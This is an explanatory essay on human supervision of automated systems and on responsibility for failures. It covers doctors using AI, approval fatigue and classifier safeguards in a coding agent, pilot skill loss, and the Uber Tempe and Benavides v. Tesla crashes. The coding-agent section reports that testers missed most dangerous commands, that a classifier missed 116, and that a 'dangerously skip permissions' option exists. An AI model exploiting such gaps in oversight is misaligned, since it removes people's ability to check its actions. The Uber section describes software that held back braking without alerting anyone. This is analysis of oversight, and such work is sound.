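The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than at the start. This is reassuring but doesn't refute the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval runs from 24% lower odds to 12% higher, without adjusting for differences between patients. The lower end would mean a fall from about 28% to 23%, almost as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and the first and last phases were more than a year apart on average, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

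The two teams also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients, while the Norwegians had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using the software. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the software was on, a habit that might carry over to the next patient. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the software much, since they found no more polyps with it than without it.

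A driver who uses lane centring on the motorway and steers by hand in town switches back and forth much as the Polish doctors did. The Polish result is therefore the closer parallel to driving, although the Norwegian study had the stronger design.

### Approval prompts for software agents

On a quiet motorway, a supervisor has too little to respond to. AI agents that write software have created the opposite problem, because they ask for attention too often. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, edits a programmer's files and runs commands on her computer. With its original settings, it works roughly like this:

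1. The programmer describes a task.
2. The agent looks through her files, which it can generally do without asking, as Mboizi (2026), in *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users*, explains.
3. Before it changes a file or runs a command, it stops and shows her what it intends to do.
4. She approves or refuses.
5. It carries on until the next change or command, then asks again.

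Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. This happens because nearly every request is harmless, and pressing a key gets the work moving again, while reading the command takes time. The Tesla drivers who learned to nudge the wheel when a reminder appeared took a similar shortcut.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, quoted an earlier company figure of 93%. These high rates don't prove that people have stopped checking, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if only three in 100 deserved a refusal.

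A test with known dangers is more informative. According to the software blog Hyrax, Anthropic gave 1,053 dangerous commands to testers, who caught 143 (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main problem, because even fresh testers let about five in six through. Judging a line of code in a few seconds is hard, and Bainbridge had warned that people can't check a computer's decisions as fast as it makes them.

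Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work, and Hyrax infers that they read plans but click through individual commands. That is plausible, since a plan comes only once and is written in ordinary language. But people can also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the rejection rates for plans and commands don't measure the same kind of checking.

### What the developers changed

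Programmers already had two ways to avoid the requests. They could run the agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer where it can do little harm, but they had to set up each new capability by hand. Or they could turn off all the checks with an option Anthropic named "dangerously skip permissions".

In March 2026 Anthropic added a third, auto mode, in which the AI makes the permission decisions itself and separate safeguards check each action before it runs (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). Anthropic made it the default for Pro, Max and Team subscribers from 14 August, but large business customers still have to choose it.

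In the test with dangerous commands, the classifier (the software that decides which commands to block) stopped 937 of the 1,053, or 89%, and did as well late in a session as early on. Anthropic ran this test on its own product and benefits when agents work longer without interruption, but the gap between 89% and 13.6% is too large for a modest bias to explain. A classifier that blocked everything would score 100%, so a classifier's value also depends on how many harmless commands it stops.

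The remaining 116 commands would have run without anyone looking. Adding the human reviewer back wouldn't help much. If people caught 13.6% of what the classifier missed, they would stop about 16 more commands, but they would have to answer every request. The programmer remains as a backup when the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent goes back to asking her. By then she may have been away for an hour and will need time to find out what the agent has been doing.

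### Pausing an agent and stopping a car

A coding agent that asks for approval can usually wait for it. If the programmer goes to lunch, her files stay unchanged and she loses only time. But a car on a motorway keeps moving while its driver thinks, and if it stops, it may block a lane.

Bainbridge drew this distinction for industrial plants. She thought the machine should shut a plant down automatically where that is simple and cheap. It is harder when someone or something must keep the process stable, as with an aircraft in flight. Most of an agent's work can be stopped like such a plant, but a car on a motorway is closer to the aircraft. A driverless taxi that stops to consult a remote assistant is in between, because the passenger can wait but the traffic behind may not be able to.

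Software developers can have a person check an action before the agent takes it, whereas a car has to start driving again or start braking whether or not its driver has understood the question. But even minor pauses add up when the agent asks a hundred times. Users then can't start a large task and walk away, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The company says that teams using auto mode submit about 25% more finished changes, though early adopters may have been more productive anyway.

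Some actions also can't be undone. An agent can delete the only copy of a customer's records in less than a second, and stopping it afterwards won't bring them back. An agent halfway through moving a live database may do more damage by stopping than by finishing. The programmer needs to decide carefully before the agent begins tasks like these, and she is more likely to do so if it hasn't already asked her about fifty trivial ones.

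### Does practice keep skills alive?

Bainbridge's simplest remedy was to let operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift. Where that was impractical, she wanted simulators. A crude one can teach people how a process behaves, but they need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommended teaching general strategies for working out what is wrong.

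The evidence from pilots gives this idea mixed support. Eleven of the 16 pilots in the 747 study sometimes flew with the autopilot off to keep in practice, but most of them still used the flight director, which shows pilots what control movements to make. Casner and colleagues think this probably isn't enough to keep instrument scanning sharp. They recommend more frequent practice of navigation and fault-finding, and cite good evidence that computer simulators can help. But the pilots who had practised odd readings showed no measurable benefit, possibly because airlines rehearse the same few familiar faults. The Air France co-pilots' simulator session had the same weakness.

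The BEA therefore recommended that European regulators require regular exercises in flying by hand near a stall and recovering from one, including at high altitude. This is more specific than telling pilots to switch off the autopilot occasionally, and it addresses the gap the accident exposed. But the exercises can't prepare a crew for the next unfamiliar fault or reproduce the shock of a real one at night.

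Casner and colleagues also considered asking pilots to follow the automation more actively, for instance by working out each step themselves and comparing it with the computer's. They doubted whether people could keep this up with a system that rarely fails. In medicine, the Norwegian results suggest that doctors who go back to working alone can perform about as well as before, but the researchers did not test whether regular periods without AI prevent a loss of skill.

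A carmaker could borrow the idea of hands-on time by asking the driver to steer for ten minutes in every hour. This would keep her familiar with the car and might make her a little more alert. But it would mostly exercise the skill that pilots lost least, and ten quiet minutes on a motorway would teach her almost nothing about dealing with a lorry stopped in her lane. She would need a simulator to practise that, and someone would have to require her to use it.

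## Who answers for a crash when control was shared

A driver who stopped watching an hour ago, or whose skill has faded from disuse, may still be held responsible for a crash. Most people think someone deserves blame only if she had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what she was doing. Automation makes both conditions harder to meet. A Level 2 driver doesn't choose the car's path from moment to moment, and she may not know that glare has kept its cameras from seeing the road. But traffic law generally gives her all of a driver's duties.

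### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this mismatch after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame for a failure she barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no gauge that directly measured the water level in the reactor. The operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, so they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators made things worse, but they were relying on a control panel that other people had designed.

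Elish also criticises how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, the failure counts as the pilot's. Level 3 cars could have the same problem. A car that gives its driver ten seconds to take over has followed the rule, even if she needed fifteen to understand what was happening on the road.

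Elish writes about whom the public blames, not who is legally liable, and she accepts that it isn't always the operator. In the 1980s, for example, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and by the time the press reported the story, investigators had traced the problem to the manufacturer's software.

Many people would reply that it is fair to hold a driver to a duty she has clearly accepted. A lifeguard who reads a novel on duty can't excuse himself by saying that swimmers rarely drown. A person can also be at fault without having control at the last second. A man who falls asleep at the wheel has no control when he hits a tree, but he chose to keep driving while tired.

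This reply works well against a driver who picks up her phone, but less well against one who tries to pay attention and loses focus, as research on vigilance suggests many people will. The second driver made no choice comparable to the tired man's, unless switching the system on counts, and its maker sold it to her as a way to relax.

### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV with an experimental Uber system designed to drive a mapped route by itself, but a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had to watch the road and step in when necessary, much like a Level 2 driver. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds before the crash.

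| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What Vasquez did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not yet detected Herzberg | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected her and labelled her a vehicle | Kept looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "other" and "vehicle" | Kept looking down |
| 2.6 | Labelled her a bicycle | Kept looking down |
| 1.5 | Labelled her "other" and planned to steer round her | Kept looking down |
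| 1.2 | Predicted a collision and held back the brakes for one second | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow gently | Began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time. But each time the software changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. Uber's engineers also hadn't programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company trained its safety drivers for that.

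By the time the software predicted a collision, avoiding it required harder braking than Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared. When that happened, the car waited a second in case the alarm was false. It left the emergency to the human behind the wheel but did not alert her. After that second, it would brake hard only if it could still avoid the crash completely. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. If it had braked at that limit as soon as it predicted the collision, it would have hit her at about 17 miles an hour, ignoring the time brakes take to reach full force.

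The Volvo also had its own collision warning and emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Its emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but a British research centre's track test with a dummy and a bicycle also found that the car would stop in time or slow sharply.

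Vasquez had streamed a television show on her phone throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of her time looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed no such activity. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

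### Who could have prevented it most cheaply?

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It also found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers weakly and not protecting against automation complacency. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The agency doesn't assign legal fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

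A different way to judge responsibility is to ask who could have prevented the crash, and at what cost. The American judge Learned Hand expressed a similar idea as a formula in 1947. A person is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of that harm. Suppose that checking a safety driver's video costs $2,000 a year and removes a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a death. If we value a life at $13 million, roughly the US government's figure for such decisions, the check is worth $13,000 a year, so a company that skips it is negligent. The probability is invented, and in practice it is the hardest number to find.

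By this test, Vasquez does badly, because she could easily have watched the road and Uber was paying her to do it. The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which seems too generous, since she put the phone in place before the drive began. Herzberg could have walked about 380 feet to a crosswalk, though a decorative brick path on the median looked as if it was meant for crossing where she did. The city later replaced the path with rocks.

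Uber could also have taken several inexpensive precautions. It already filmed its drivers but rarely looked at the video. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Keeping the second person would have cost a wage, but that person would probably have objected to the driver watching a television show. The radar conflict was harder to fix, but Uber had moved its own radars to another frequency by the time it resumed testing that December. According to Fortune (2019), Uber also told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

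Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. Prosecutors said in 2019 that they had found no basis for charging Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, but she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

Elish's idea only partly fits this outcome. Elish recounts that within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. But Vasquez had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, because they lacked the information they needed and she only had to look up. Punishing her was less unfair than leaving the people who removed the second driver and ignored the video without a comparable penalty.

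### *Benavides v. Tesla*

Civil courts can divide responsibility in ways that criminal courts usually can't. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

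In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The compensation covers only Tesla's 33% share, so the jury must have valued the whole loss at about $129 million.

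The plaintiffs argued that the car lacked three safeguards:

- a geofence, which would have stopped Autopilot from working on that kind of road
- a camera to check that the driver was watching
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane

Florida courts have two tests for a defective product. A product fails the first if it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. It fails the second if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting that design made the product unreasonably dangerous. Under both tests, the court must judge a 2019 car by what engineers knew in 2019.

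The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, argues that the car passes both. It says that the three safeguards weren't standard in 2019, that everyone knew Autopilot drivers had to pay attention, and that braking for objects beside the road would cause dangerous false alarms. It adds that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and that no car from that year could have prevented the crash.

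The point about false alarms is strong, for the same reasons that emergency braking is hard to tune. The point about industry custom is weaker, because GM's Super Cruise had offered both a geofence and a driver-facing camera since 2017. That year, after a fatal Autopilot crash in Williston, Florida, the NTSB recommended that six carmakers find better ways to sense whether drivers were engaged. A car that already knew its location needed little more than a map and software to enforce a geofence, though this would also have stopped careful drivers from using Autopilot on the excluded roads.

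The brief also calls McGee's behaviour misuse. But by its own account, the consumer test covers products used "in a reasonably foreseeable manner", and it is highly foreseeable that a driver will reach for a phone while the car steers. Whether the safeguards would have changed anything is harder to answer. McGee might have bent down for his phone in an ordinary car. If he did it because he believed Autopilot would brake for him, a geofence that disabled Autopilot there would have removed that belief. Nobody can know for certain, so the jury had to judge which was more likely.

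In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If that limit is based on Tesla's share of the compensation, the total would fall to about $170 million.

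The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns of an "innovation tax" that would discourage carmakers from adding safety technology. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability gives companies a reason to build safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both effects are possible. The Chamber's warning would be more convincing if Autopilot were clearly a safety feature, but independent studies have found little sign that partial automation prevents crashes. If liability makes a carmaker add a camera before it sells a convenience feature, that seems a reasonable tradeoff.

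In September, the victims' side told the court that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla was still asking the court to vacate the verdict and blaming McGee's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

### What a name tells the driver

If blame depends partly on what a driver knew, then what the carmaker told her matters. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot" misled consumers. The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state. The DMV put the penalty on hold and gave Tesla about two months to correct its marketing. Tesla stopped using the term in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the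 DMV said it would not suspend the licences.

Tesla also faces claims from buyers who say it deceived them about its cars' ability to drive themselves. Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class* reports that the company wants an appeals court to stop them from suing as a group, arguing that nothing proves they all saw the disputed statement on its website. Even if this argument is sound, it doesn't address whether the statement was true.

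Giving the system an accurate name is among the cheapest precautions a carmaker can take, though it might reduce sales. It probably wouldn't have made Vasquez put her phone away, since she had three weeks of training and knew what her job was. It could do more for an owner who learned about the system from an advertisement.

### Who answers at each level

Under partial automation (Level 2), the driver is normally responsible for the driving. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot left a freeway near Los Angeles, ran a red light and killed two people. Its driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and received probation. The carmaker can share the cost if a court finds a defect, as in *Benavides*, but victims may need years of litigation and expensive experts to prove the defect.

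This arrangement gives drivers a reason to watch the road, and someone who would otherwise text can easily do so. The arrangement makes less sense for a driver who wants to watch but can't keep it up for hours. The carmaker can improve the attention checks in every car with one update, so it should bear part of the cost when weak checks contribute to a crash.

At Level 3, known as conditional automation, some carmakers have promised to take responsibility. Volvo said in 2015 that it would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself, and Mercedes later made a similar promise for Drive Pilot. Such a promise can reassure a customer, but it doesn't bind the police or determine who was driving. Responsibility could also still be disputed if the driver responded late to a takeover request.

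German law has dealt with part of this problem since 2017. It lets the driver turn her attention away from the road but requires her to stay ready and to take over promptly when the car signals her to or when the need is obvious. The registered keeper's insurance covers injured people whether a person or the software was driving, so they can be paid before that question is settled.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a "user-in-charge", a person who is in a position to drive while an authorised car drives itself. The user can't be guilty of offences that arise from how the car drives itself, such as speeding or running a red light. She must still insure the car and keep it roadworthy, and she loses her immunity if she doesn't respond to a takeover request in the time allowed. The company behind the system answers to the regulator for how the car drives itself, and its managers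 can face prosecution if the company hides or misstates safety information. Under a 2018 law, the insurer pays the victims first and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault.

This puts the duty on the company that can fix the software, and leaves the user one task that she can reasonably perform. Responsibility is harder to assign when a crash happens just after she takes over, because she was driving but could have done little to prevent it. The company could have had the car brake first or ask her to take over sooner, so a fair inquiry has to include what happened before the handover.

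The British immunity is mostly not yet in force. The government aims to fully implement the Act in the second half of 2027. It chose to start with permits for small driverless taxi and bus services, which it planned for spring 2026. The Act also lets ministers reserve certain marketing terms for authorised vehicles, which would prevent some arguments about names like Autopilot.

**Driverless operation.** In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a driverless Waymo after an illegal U-turn but had no one to ticket. Since July 2026, California law has let officers send the company a "notice of noncompliance" instead. The company must forward the notice to the DMV, which can investigate and restrict or suspend the company's permit.

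The notice is not a fine, but a few hundred dollars would matter little to a company with thousands of cars, while losing permission to operate would be very costly. The law also sends the complaint to the party best able to act on it, even if a remote worker made the mistake, as when an agent misread a school bus's signals in Austin. The agent could have prevented that one violation by answering correctly, but only the company could change the training, the software and the hours its cars were on the road.
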